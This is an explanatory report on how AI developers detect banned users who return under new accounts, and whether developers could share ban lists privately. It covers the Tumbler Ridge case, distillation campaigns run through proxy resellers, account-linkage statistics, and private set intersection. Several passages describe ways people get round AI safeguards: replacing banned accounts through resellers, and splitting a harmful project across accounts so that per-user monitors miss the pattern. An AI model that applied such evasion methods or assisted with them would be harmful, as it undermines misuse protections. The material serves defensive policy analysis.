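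OpenAI's failure to detect the attacker's second account was separate from its decision not to call the police in June 2025. It could have called the police and still missed the account, or closed the account on the day the attacker opened it without telling anyone.

The lawsuits focus on OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that British Columbia's government sued the company on 21 September 2026, claiming that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy". This would be hard to prove. AP reported that the attacker had a history of mental health contacts with police, and nobody knows what officers would have done with a report about chatbot conversations eight months before the attack.

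Thirty further complaints, filed on 2 September by people who were at the school, add the allegation that the OpenAI team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled a recommendation to alert the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

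A list shared among developers would have added little to the check that failed, because OpenAI was looking for its own former user and already had her record. It could have helped another developer recognise her if she had gone there, but the reported failure involved only ChatGPT. The list also would not have alerted the police unless its rules required someone to contact them.

### The Roblox account

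CityNews reported in February that Roblox, an online gaming platform, had also banned the attacker, in connection with a game that encouraged users to go on a virtual shooting spree, but gave no date for the ban. If Roblox had banned her before the attack, her account there might be a better argument for sharing records, because two companies would each have held some worrying evidence, and either might have taken its own more seriously after seeing the other's.

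However, Roblox's statement suggests that it acted after the attack. The company said it had removed the account "connected to this horrifying incident", according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). YouTube also removed a channel associated with the attacker, and said it did so after the attack. If Roblox also acted after the attack, it had no ban to share during the eight months when a warning might have been useful. It might still have had earlier reports or activity logs, but sharing those would require a much broader scheme than a list of bans.

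### What OpenAI promised to change

One of O'Leary's four main commitments was that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of repeat violators and "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders". This priority makes sense, because a company can afford to have staff examine a doubtful match when the original ban was for planning violence, but probably not when it was for spam. Under the same commitment, the company would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violations. O'Leary gave no target or deadline for better detection, and no way for outsiders to tell whether it had improved.

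OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria for referring users to the police to cover those who pose an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed a target, means and time in ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also committed to keep refining the criteria with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and have ChatGPT direct users in distress to local help. AP reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the change in thresholds "cold comfort" for the families.

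O'Leary mentioned the rest of the industry only when she offered, in general terms, to consult it and to develop best practices for police referrals and model behaviour. She did not promise to tell other developers about dangerous users.

### Investigations and court rulings up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no Canadian authority appears to have published a finding on why OpenAI missed the second account. In July the RCMP was still analysing devices and online accounts with help from the FBI, and had not ruled out charges, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. A coroner's inquest was also still to come, and the Opposition News Network reported in *As the Nation Mourns, A Coroner's Inquest Begins* that the chief coroner thought it might look at how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police.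 The outlet is a partisan newsletter, so this is weak evidence of what the inquest will cover.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting documents from OpenAI. The office asked the company in February for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the attacker, opened an investigation in June after OpenAI did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, so it may not explain the second account even if the office wins. Four Canadian privacy regulators found OpenAI in breach of privacy law in 2026, but their investigation began in 2023 and concerned training data, according to BetaKit's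 *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

The California lawsuits may reveal more about the second account. In April, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) noted that its contents were still unknown to the public. In September, the magazine published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out that the article did not describe its sources. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons. The parties had to file largely unredacted complaints by 8 December and then negotiate redactions to the complete logs over the following weeks, according to Infobae's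 *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The logs could show when the attacker began using the second account and whether she wrote anything there that OpenAI's monitoring should have caught. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act supported secrecy, but the judge found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding is relevant to shared lists because CNAS thought the Act might prevent developers from disclosing customer records to one another. It doesn't settle the question for the industry, since it rests on one company's failure to prove its point in a dispute over sealing, and another court could decide differently after fuller argument.

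### Resellers that replace banned accounts

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 were far larger. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese laboratories.

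Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to its report, the laboratories got around this by paying proxy services, which resell access to AI models through accounts they control. The resellers spread these accounts across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, so closing one account does little to disrupt them. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic wrote. A single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic did not say how many of these were among the 24,000, so the two figures may overlap.

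After such a ban, it is the reseller that returns. The laboratory was never a customer under its own name, and it loses little when one of the reseller's accounts closes. A record of the closed account's name and email address would be of little use to another developer, because the reseller can discard those details along with the account. A record of what the reseller's accounts have in common would be more useful. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. These can link accounts that are active together, but they link a new account to a closed one only if the reseller keeps using the same methods. Anthropic did not report how often it recognised a replacement account.

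Matching at sign-up is also difficult because a replacement account has not yet done anything unusual. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. By then, the reseller has obtained many of the answers it wanted.

Sharing a reseller's details could also harm other people. The network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic put the network's addresses or payment details on a shared list, other developers might refuse those customers too.

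A developer may also have a reason to delay banning an account. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic valued the chance to see how such a campaign develops, and did not say how soon it closed the accounts. Watching a campaign can produce better evidence, but a list that contains only bans would have no entry for the campaign until the developer banned the accounts.

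Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", in addition to the partners that had helped confirm who was behind the campaigns. It did not report whether any recipient had closed an account as a result.

### Doubts about attribution and motive

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. The evidence it described also varies in strength. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and found that the timing fitted the company's public product plans. Tracing an account to a researcher is good evidence that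 the person used Claude, but weaker evidence that the employer ordered it. A match in timing would prove little by itself, since many AI companies release models every month.

The volumes are also uncertain. A proxy service may mix several customers' requests, and Anthropic did not explain how it identified the ones from the laboratory or how large the error might be.

Anthropic inferred that the purpose of the campaigns was distillation because of their high volume, repetitive structure and focus on capabilities useful for training. A laboratory might send many prompts to a rival's model to compare it with its own, or to build an ordinary product. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few enough that testing could plausibly explain some of them, but its prompts also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers, which is more useful for training than for testing.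 Testing is also a poor explanation for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Distillation seems the most likely purpose, at least of the largest campaign, though outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the traffic.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and it used the same report to argue that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. These interests don't make the report wrong, but they make outside confirmation more valuable. How much the unnamed partners' confirmation adds depends on how they reached it. A partner that had already traced the same activity to the same laboratory would provide strong support. If a partner only found Anthropic's indicators in its own logs, that would show that one operator used both services, but not whom the operator worked for.

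### FoloToy and OpenAI's models

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had discussed sexual subjects with testers and told them where to find dangerous household objects. The toy ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its toys off sale. FoloToy soon resumed sales and still claimed to offer OpenAI's models.

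FoloToy may have evaded the ban by opening a new account that OpenAI failed to recognise, or OpenAI may have restored the company's access after it changed the toy. The claim may also have been out of date or untrue, with the toy running on another company's model. Another possibility is that FoloToy reached OpenAI's models through a cloud provider or reseller, in which case OpenAI might not have known who the final customer was. That would have broken the ban only if the ban covered indirect use.

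Only OpenAI's or an intermediary's account records could settle the matter. Asking the toy which model it runs on would not help much, because language models often answer that question wrongly.

PIRG also tested AI developers' checks on new customers. Such a test can help show how easily a banned toy maker could open another account, but not whether FoloToy did so. A developer could ask every applicant whether they plan to build children's products and still not notice that it had banned one of them the month before, unless it also compared applicants with a list of banned customers.

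### Why the cases give no rate

All these cases became public for unusual reasons. OpenAI found the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case because its holder had killed eight people and been named in the news. Without the attack, the company might never have found it, and the public would probably not have heard of the first account either. Anthropic described only campaigns that it had detected and chose to disclose. FoloToy attracted attention because a consumer group happened to be testing its toys.

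Successful checks rarely become news. If OpenAI's system stopped a thousand banned people from returning in the month it missed the attacker, nobody outside the company would know. People who return unnoticed are missing from the public record too, so the reported cases could make matching look either worse or better than it is. These cases also tend to involve extreme harm or well-known companies, and a system that misses a determined reseller might still catch most returning spammers.

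Calculating a return rate would require knowing how many banned people tried to come back and how many succeeded. Developers have published neither number. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported equal about 0.2% of the 11.4 million it banned in the first half of 2026, but this percentage does not measure how often banned users return. The two counts may cover different periods, one reseller can hold thousands of accounts, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 replaced an account it had already closed. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the number of unseen cases, but they need overlapping records from several sources, and the handful of news stories available does not provide them.

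## Experiments on recognising a banned person behind a new account

Developers don't publish how often they recognise a returning person, but some of their rules are public, and researchers have tested several ways of linking accounts. The simplest checks look for an identifier shared by the banned account and the new one. When no identifier is conclusive, a developer can combine weaker similarities, such as a shared city or a similar way of writing, but it will make more mistakes.

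### Exact matching on identifiers

In exact matching, a developer compares an identifier on a new account with each one on banned accounts and reports a match only if the two are identical. The check takes little computation, and the result is easy to explain to a customer who complains. It fails if the person changes the identifier, so the check's usefulness depends mostly on how hard the identifier is to replace.

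Email addresses are the easiest identifiers to replace, and phone numbers are harder. A payment token is a value that a payment company gives a merchant in place of a card number. The same card may produce different tokens for different merchants, so a token that helps one developer recognise a returning customer may not help another. A device identifier, which software computes from hardware or browser settings, stays the same when a person changes email address, but everyone who uses the device shares it.

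OpenAI's help pages describe some exact matching of phone numbers. According to *How many times can I use the same phone number*, up to three accounts can use the same number when generating their first API key, the credential a program uses to reach the company's models. OpenAI also removes a phone number from its system 30 days after a consumer deletes a ChatGPT account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation. This implies that it keeps a banned user's number for longer and could recognise it later. The three-account limit does not itself check for banned users, because a banned user's number can be within the limit.

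OpenAI applies a similar rule to app store accounts. Someone who tries to subscribe to ChatGPT through an Apple or Google Play account already linked to another ChatGPT account gets an error message, according to OpenAI's *Why am I seeing a message that my subscription is associated*. The rule probably exists to keep billing in order, but it shows that the company can compare a payment identifier across accounts at purchase. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a limit on accounts per physical device or bank card.

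### Identity documents

A verified identity, meaning a name and date of birth checked against a government document, is harder to replace than any of these. But a person who shows a passport the first time and a driving licence the second will have two document numbers, so the developer would have to compare names and birth dates, which strangers sometimes share.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government identification and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The outlet also reported that Persona, which runs the checks, collects templates of facial geometry. Such a template could in principle link two accounts even if their holder had shown different documents. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that the checks apply to "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities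 and routine integrity checks, so many users may never face one. Anthropic says it verifies users partly to prevent abuse and enforce its policies, but does not say whether it compares newly verified people with those it has banned.

OpenAI's rule on multiple accounts is stricter, at least as written. As of October 2026, *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. In April 2025, Singh (2025) reported that one document could verify an organisation every 90 days, so the same person could verify several in a year. The newer rule mentions no waiting period after which a person can verify a second one.

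However, OpenAI requires this verification only for certain products, features and models. People who fail it keep the access they already have. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company occasionally asks other users for identification. A banned person who opened an ordinary account and avoided the restricted features might therefore never have to show a document.

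Uneven checks can also lead people to switch developers. The Information described a co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Anthropic's coding tool the same week Anthropic began its identity checks, though he did not know whether the checks were the cause. He switched to OpenAI's Codex, which did not require identification, although OpenAI also barred customers in China.

A verified identity would be the most useful identifier on a shared list, but Anthropic has promised to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. Its contracts allow those partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. A verification company that worked for several developers might notice the same face or name at two of them, but it is unclear whether telling them would count as "fraud prevention". Anthropic's promise that the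 data will be used only to confirm who someone is suggests that it would not.

### Adding up weaker evidence

Most of what a developer knows about a new account does not prove who owns it. Probabilistic record linkage combines such evidence, usually with the method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as device or city, the method uses two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field matches when both accounts belong to the same person, and the second, *u*, is the chance that it matches when they belong to different people. A matching field adds a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*) bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the accounts belong to one person.

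Suppose a developer bans somebody and knows that this person has opened one of the next 10,001 accounts. Before any evidence, the odds that a given account is the right one are 1 to 10,000. The banned person reuses the same device 70% of the time (*m* = 0.7), while a stranger's account shows that device one time in 10,000 (*u* = 0.0001). A matching device therefore multiplies the odds by 7,000, which is a weight of 12.8 bits. For the city, *m* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.01, so a match multiplies the odds by 80, a weight of 6.3 bits.

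If the two fields are independent, agreement on both multiplies the odds of a match by 7,000 × 80 = 560,000. This raises the odds from 1:10,000 to 56:1, a probability of about 98%. Disagreement on a field counts against a match, with a weight of log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), and a missing field has a weight of zero. The table gives all four combinations.

| Device | City | Total weight | Odds that it is the same person | Probability |
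|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | +19.1 bits | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| Agrees | Differs | +10.5 bits | 1 to 7 | 12% |
| Differs | Agrees | +4.6 bits | 1 to 417 | 0.2% |
| Differs | Differs | −4.0 bits | 1 to 165,000 | 0.0006% |

The 98% figure depends on *m*, which a developer can estimate only from the returning people it has caught. Those it missed probably changed devices more often. If the true *m* for devices were 0.1 rather than 0.7, agreement on both fields would still give odds of 8 to 1 that the accounts belong to the same person. But only 8% of returning people would match on both fields, down from 56%. People who take precautions therefore reduce a check's recall much more than the reliability of its matches.

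The result also depends on how many records the developer compares, and the example had only one. By the same figures, a stranger matches any particular record on both fields about once in a million comparisons. If a developer compared each new account with records of all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, an innocent newcomer would match about 11 of them on average. Many of those accounts presumably share devices and cities, so the matches would cluster on some newcomers. Even so, the starting odds that any given pair belongs to the same person have to fall as a list grows. A shared list would be longer than any one developer's, which is a reason to share only the more serious bans.

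### Shared households and offices

Multiplying 7,000 by 80 is valid only if two people whose accounts show the same device are no more likely than any other two people to live in the same city. In practice they are much more likely to, because they are usually relatives or flatmates.

In the extreme case, everyone who shares a device also shares a city, so agreement on the city can't rule out other members of the household. The chance that a stranger agrees on both fields is then 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 if the fields were independent. The combined evidence multiplies the odds by only 0.56/0.0001 = 5,600, giving final odds of 0.56 to 1, or a probability of about 36%. The match that looked almost conclusive under independence is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

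Offices cause the same problem with other identifiers. Colleagues may share a network address, a company payment card and an email domain. If a developer banned one employee and gave each of these matches full weight as separate evidence, the next colleague to sign up would look like the banned person, although all three matches reflect only their shared employer.

A developer can partly correct for this by treating linked fields as one piece of evidence, or by giving less weight to any device or card that already appears on several accounts. This helps innocent relatives, but also a banned person who shares a computer with them. To tell the two apart, the developer needs evidence that differs between members of a household, such as identity documents or what each person writes.

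### The Wikipedia experiment

Wikipedia is a convenient place to test whether behaviour can identify a returning person, because its edits are public and its moderators investigate people suspected of running several accounts. The 2022 study *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* used records of those investigations collected in March 2021. After merging overlapping cases, the researchers had 18,707 groups of accounts, each run by one operator. They paired banned accounts with accounts that the same operator opened afterwards, and kept the first pair from each group that had one, which left 8,551 pairs. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban.

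The researchers compared the accounts in each pair on what they edited, how they wrote and when they were active. They used no email or network addresses, and they left usernames out of their models because a username is easy to change. Of all the pages that either account in a true pair had edited, both had edited 12% on average. When the researchers paired the same banned accounts with unrelated malicious ones, the overlap was about 0.01%. Word choice gave a smaller contrast, with an overlap of about 12% in true pairs and 5% in unrelated ones.

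They then trained simple statistical models (logistic regressions) for several tasks. In the first, the model predicted which banned users would come back, with an AUC of 0.78. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The account's editing history was the most useful information, giving an AUC of 0.72 by itself. Future evaders had typically lasted 18 days and made 15 edits before their ban, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned users. Future evaders also swore less.

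For early detection, the model distinguished returning users from ordinary newcomers after three edits with an AUC of 0.85. The features for this task appear to include the date moderators banned the new account, which nobody could know after three edits. That probably did not inflate the result much, because timing features alone did no better than guessing. A related model, which separated returning users from other malicious accounts at the time of a ban, reached 0.90.

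The most impressive result came from a ranking task. The model received an account known to belong to a returning user, along with about 50 recently banned accounts, and ranked them by how likely each was to be that user's earlier account. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.97. This measure is the average score across cases, where a case scores 1 if the right account comes first, a half if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on. A mean of 0.97 implies the right account came first at least 94% of the time. The right account was among the top five in 99% of cases.

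There is also some evidence that people find it hard to disguise their habits. About 32% of the returning accounts lasted longer than the banned ones they replaced. Their usernames differed more from the old ones, and their holders swore slightly less than before, but they returned to the same pages even more than the other returning users did. The ban-time detection model recognised these accounts about as well as those that moderators caught sooner.

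However, these figures probably overstate how well the model would recognise people who take real care to hide their identity. Every returning account in the study had been caught. The researchers cite a Reddit figure that moderators identify only 10% of evaders, and the other 90% may behave quite differently. Moderators may also have linked many of the Wikipedia accounts because the accounts edited the same pages, in which case the model partly learned to repeat the moderators' reasoning. The ranking task was also much easier than checking a real list, because the right answer was always among the 50 candidates. A developer with thousands of records would usually be checking a newcomer who appeared in none of them.

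### Why public edits are a poor guide to private chats

The researchers suggest that their methods could work on other social platforms. Recognising a banned person is harder on AI services, which have no public pages that the person must return to. A Wikipedia editor who wants to change a particular article has to go back to that article, which gives the editor away. Somebody banned from a chatbot for writing scam letters can write them from a new account in fresh conversations, alongside many other customers who ask for help with letters.

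Prompts also reveal less about their writers. Many are short, and others are mostly pasted documents or code that somebody else wrote. Companies that build products on a developer's models send prompts from thousands of their own users through one account, so the style of those prompts does not identify any one person. Misuse sometimes leaves a recognisable pattern, such as the repeated prompts in the distillation campaigns, but the pattern may identify an operation rather than a person.

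Comparing accounts across companies is harder still because chats, unlike Wikipedia edits, are private. A developer can compare a new customer's chats with those of its own banned users, but it cannot see what a customer wrote to another company's model. To repeat the Wikipedia experiment across companies, the developer that banned the user would have to share private conversations or a numerical summary of them. Sharing a phone number for matching, perhaps as a hash, discloses much less.

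The Wikipedia data also predate ChatGPT. People can now ask a language model to rewrite a text, which may remove many of the stylistic habits the study measured. But newer models may also detect similarities that BERT, the 2018 language model used in the study, would have missed. The Wikipedia results cannot show which effect is larger.

### Few evaders among many accounts

Precision falls further when evaders are rarer than the one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts and 10,000 belong to people evading a ban. A check with 90% recall finds 9,000 of these. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it adds about 100,000 false matches, and only 8% of the flagged accounts belong to evaders. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one innocent account in 100,000.

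The 90% catch rate is also generous for a check that relies on behaviour. An AUC of 0.85 is not comparable to that figure, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag a large share of innocent users. If the scores of evaders and innocent users both followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.85 would catch only about 5% of evaders at a false-match rate of 0.1%. In the example above, it would find roughly 500 evaders and still flag 100,000 innocent accounts. The Wikipedia scores may not have followed such curves, so the 5% is only an illustration, but a developer that bought a matching tool because of its AUC could find that it catches far fewer evaders than expected.

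This many false matches rule out automatic refusal, which would harm innocent customers and reduce the developer's income. The Wikipedia researchers likewise wanted their tools to assist human moderators and thought suspicion alone should not justify a penalty. But reviewing 109,000 flagged accounts at five minutes each would take about 9,000 hours, or around five years of one person's full-time work.

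The developer could instead ask the flagged customers for identity documents. This works well if it verified the banned person's identity before the ban. Otherwise, a passport shows who the new customer is, but the developer has no earlier identity to compare it with. Asking might still deter some evaders, along with some innocent people who would rather not upload a passport. Identity checks at sign-up therefore help mainly with future bans, because they put a better identifier in the record.

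### Safeguards that assume one person has one account

Two papers from 2025 show, in different ways, that matching accounts to people also matters for safeguards that have little to do with shared lists.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its assistant is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The hypothetical developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and checks customers' identities so that a banned novice "will have difficulty creating new accounts". A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, which excludes well-funded laboratories and probably the larger resellers.

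Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a delay rather than a permanent exclusion, and propose to measure that delay. In the main test, hired testers try to get harmful help from the assistant. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score, but leaves the account open. To decide how much time to add, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

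The delay is then an input to a model of risk. Suppose a person could make *r* requests at *Q* requests per day without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. The person then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after *r*/*Q* days. For example, suppose the requests take 10 days and getting past the assistant's refusals takes another 5. If the person is also banned five times and needs three days to replace each account, the total is 30 days. If replacing an account takes an hour, the total is only slightly more than 15 days. The model assumes that people differ in how long they will persist, so more of them succeed when the total is shorter.

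So the argument can still hold despite some ban evasion, provided that the developer has not underestimated how quickly people return. Clymer and colleagues state this condition as an explicit claim in the safety case and support it with the skill and incentives of the testers. They also say that a developer needs to test its identity checks only once, as long as the checks stay the same. This is a weak point, because the time needed to replace an account also depends on what resellers offer, which can change. The checks in their example are also broader than those that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, which apply only to some users and features.

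The method in the second paper depends more on knowing who is behind an account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied people who pursue a harmful goal through requests that look harmless one at a time. A filter that judges each request separately tends to miss this, so they tested a defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. With the larger of the two models they tried, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained for the purpose, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms remained a serious problem when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

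These results assume that the developer can trace all of a person's requests to that person, even across separate sessions. The researchers ensured this in the experiment by assembling each simulated user's history themselves. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues concede that a determined person could defeat the defence by using several accounts, since no single history would then contain the whole pattern. They argue that new accounts take time and money to set up, that switching between them may itself look unusual, and that developers could demand stronger proof of identity or payment. They also point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, although they note that Anthropic did not specify how the activity was spread across identities.

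In this second case, a developer needs to link accounts before it has banned anyone. If a person divides a project between two accounts, or between two developers, each history may look innocent enough that neither leads to a ban. A shared list of banned users would then have no record to match. To find the pattern, developers would have to share their suspicions about customers they had not banned, which is much more intrusive than sharing a list of bans.

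## Comparing lists without disclosing the people on them

Two developers can use cryptography to find out which people are on both their lists without showing each other the remaining entries. Users can also use it to prove that they are not on a list without revealing who they are. These methods would reduce the loss of privacy from a shared list, but they can't make a poor identifier more reliable.

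### Why hashing a phone number hides little

The simplest precaution is for two companies to exchange and compare hashes of phone numbers or email addresses instead of the originals. A hash can't be reversed directly, but someone can still recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches.

*Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, by Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, measured how long it takes to recover phone numbers from their hashes. It counted about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide. Running through all of them on a consumer graphics card to look up a million hashes took about one minute for SHA-1, an older hash function, and five minutes for the newer SHA-256. Email addresses are harder to enumerate, but data breaches supply plenty of guesses. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports that in 2010, researchers tested 10.4 million addresses from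 one breach against eight social networks.

A recipient that already holds the same address may not need to guess. The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) describes the case of BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling. If a developer circulated hashes of its banned users' phone numbers, recipients could recognise their own customers, as intended, but they could also recover the numbers of people who had never used their services.

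The hashed prompts that CNAS proposed sharing are harder to reverse than hashed phone numbers, because a long, unusual prompt is much harder to guess.

### Adding a secret key

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. Nobody can test guesses without the key, so a thief who steals only the list learns very little. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a report on methods for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, points out that a computer can also index keyed hashes efficiently, so it doesn't have to compare each new entry with every old one.

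Anyone who holds the key can still hash every possible phone number and compare the results with the list. If six developers share a key so that their hashes are comparable, each has to trust the other five, including any employee with access to the key. A single operator could instead hold the key and hash the phone numbers for them, but the operator would then see every number. Under both arrangements, a leaked key exposes the whole list.

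### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection (PSI) is a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and little else. One common version uses the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public channel. Each party has its own exponent, which it never reveals.

Suppose developer A has banned Ana, Ben and Chloe. Developer B has three new customers, Ben, Dev and Eva, and wants to know whether A has banned any of them.

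1. Both developers apply the same public hash function to each phone number, which gives them a number they can calculate with.
2. Each developer raises its own hashed entries to its secret exponent. In this toy example A's exponent is 3 and B's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after division by 23.
3. They exchange the results. A shuffles its entries first so that their order reveals nothing.
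4. Each developer raises the numbers it received to its own exponent. A returns B's numbers in the order in which they arrived.
5. B looks for results that appear in both sets.

| List | Person | Hashed entry | Raised once | Raised twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A | Ben | 9 | 16 | **6** |
| A | Chloe | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| B | Ben | 9 | 8 | **6** |
| B | Dev | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Eva | 18 | 3 | 4 |

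Ben's entry becomes 6 on both lists because the order of the exponents doesn't matter: (9³)⁵ and (9⁵)³ are both 9¹⁵. B sent Ben's number first, and the first number A returned was 6, so B learns that A has banned Ben. B can't identify Ana or Chloe, because testing a guess would require A's exponent. A learns only how many customers B checked.

With a divisor of 23, anyone could find the exponents by trying them all. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponents in a practical amount of time.

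If A shuffled B's numbers before returning them, B would learn how many of its customers were on the list but not which ones. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) uses protocols that reveal only this count, for a different purpose. Two developers could use such a protocol to find out whether their lists overlap enough to make sharing worthwhile.

### What the protocol still discloses

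Each side learns the size of the other's list, and a developer may not want a rival to know how many people it has banned or how many customers it signed up that day. B also learns that Ben is a match, but not why A banned him. To find out, B has to ask A, and A then learns that Ben is now B's customer.

A more serious problem is that B can enter guesses as well as real records. B could enter the phone numbers of journalists, or of a competitor's executives, and learn whether A had banned them. Hagen and colleagues warn that PSI cannot prevent such enumeration when messaging apps use it to find a user's contacts. Their tests, on apps without PSI, show how far guessing can go if nobody limits it. Within a few weeks they queried 10% of all US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and 100% on Signal, using one laptop and a few cheap services. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* reports enumerating three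 billion WhatsApp accounts.

PSI at least makes guessing visible to A. With a shared key, B could try all 118 billion numbers alone, but under PSI A has to raise each guess to its own exponent, so it can count the queries and refuse to answer too many. This limit stops bulk guessing, but B could still hide a few hundred well-chosen numbers among a day's genuine sign-ups. PSI also doesn't ensure that A enters all its bans, and proving that a list is complete is a separate problem.

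### Large lists and more than two developers

Running time should not be an obstacle for two developers. In the Diffie–Hellman version, the work grows in proportion to the total number of entries. Suppose A enters the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in six months, B enters a million new customers, and one processor core can raise 10,000 numbers to a power each second (an assumed round figure). Each developer handles 12.4 million numbers, which takes about 21 minutes on one core. At 32 bytes per number, they exchange about 430 megabytes. *CommonSense* (2025), which proposes a way to compare sets without hiding them, notes that PSI protocols need much more communication than its own method, but 430 megabytes is trivial for companies of this size. Hagen and colleagues considered PSI too inefficient for phone apps with billions of users, a much harder case.

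Some newer multiparty protocols reveal an entry only if the number of participants holding it meets a threshold. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes one that relies on secret sharing. If the threshold is three, each participant turns an entry into one point on a hidden curve. Any three points for the same entry are enough to reconstruct the curve, while two reveal nothing. An aggregator collects the points and tries every combination of three participants.

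This could help identify a person who divides a harmful project among several developers and gives none of them enough reason for a ban. Each developer could enter the customers it suspected, and the comparison would reveal only those whom three developers suspected. However, two dishonest members could enter a person's number themselves and learn whether a third member also suspected that person.

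The aggregator's work depends heavily on the number of participants. With six developers and a threshold of three, it has 20 combinations to check, but with 20 developers and a threshold of ten, it has 184,756. The published tests use fairly small lists. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) reports tests with five participants, a threshold of three and lists of up to 65,536 entries each. Running time rose in proportion to list size, which suggests that longer lists are feasible for a small group.

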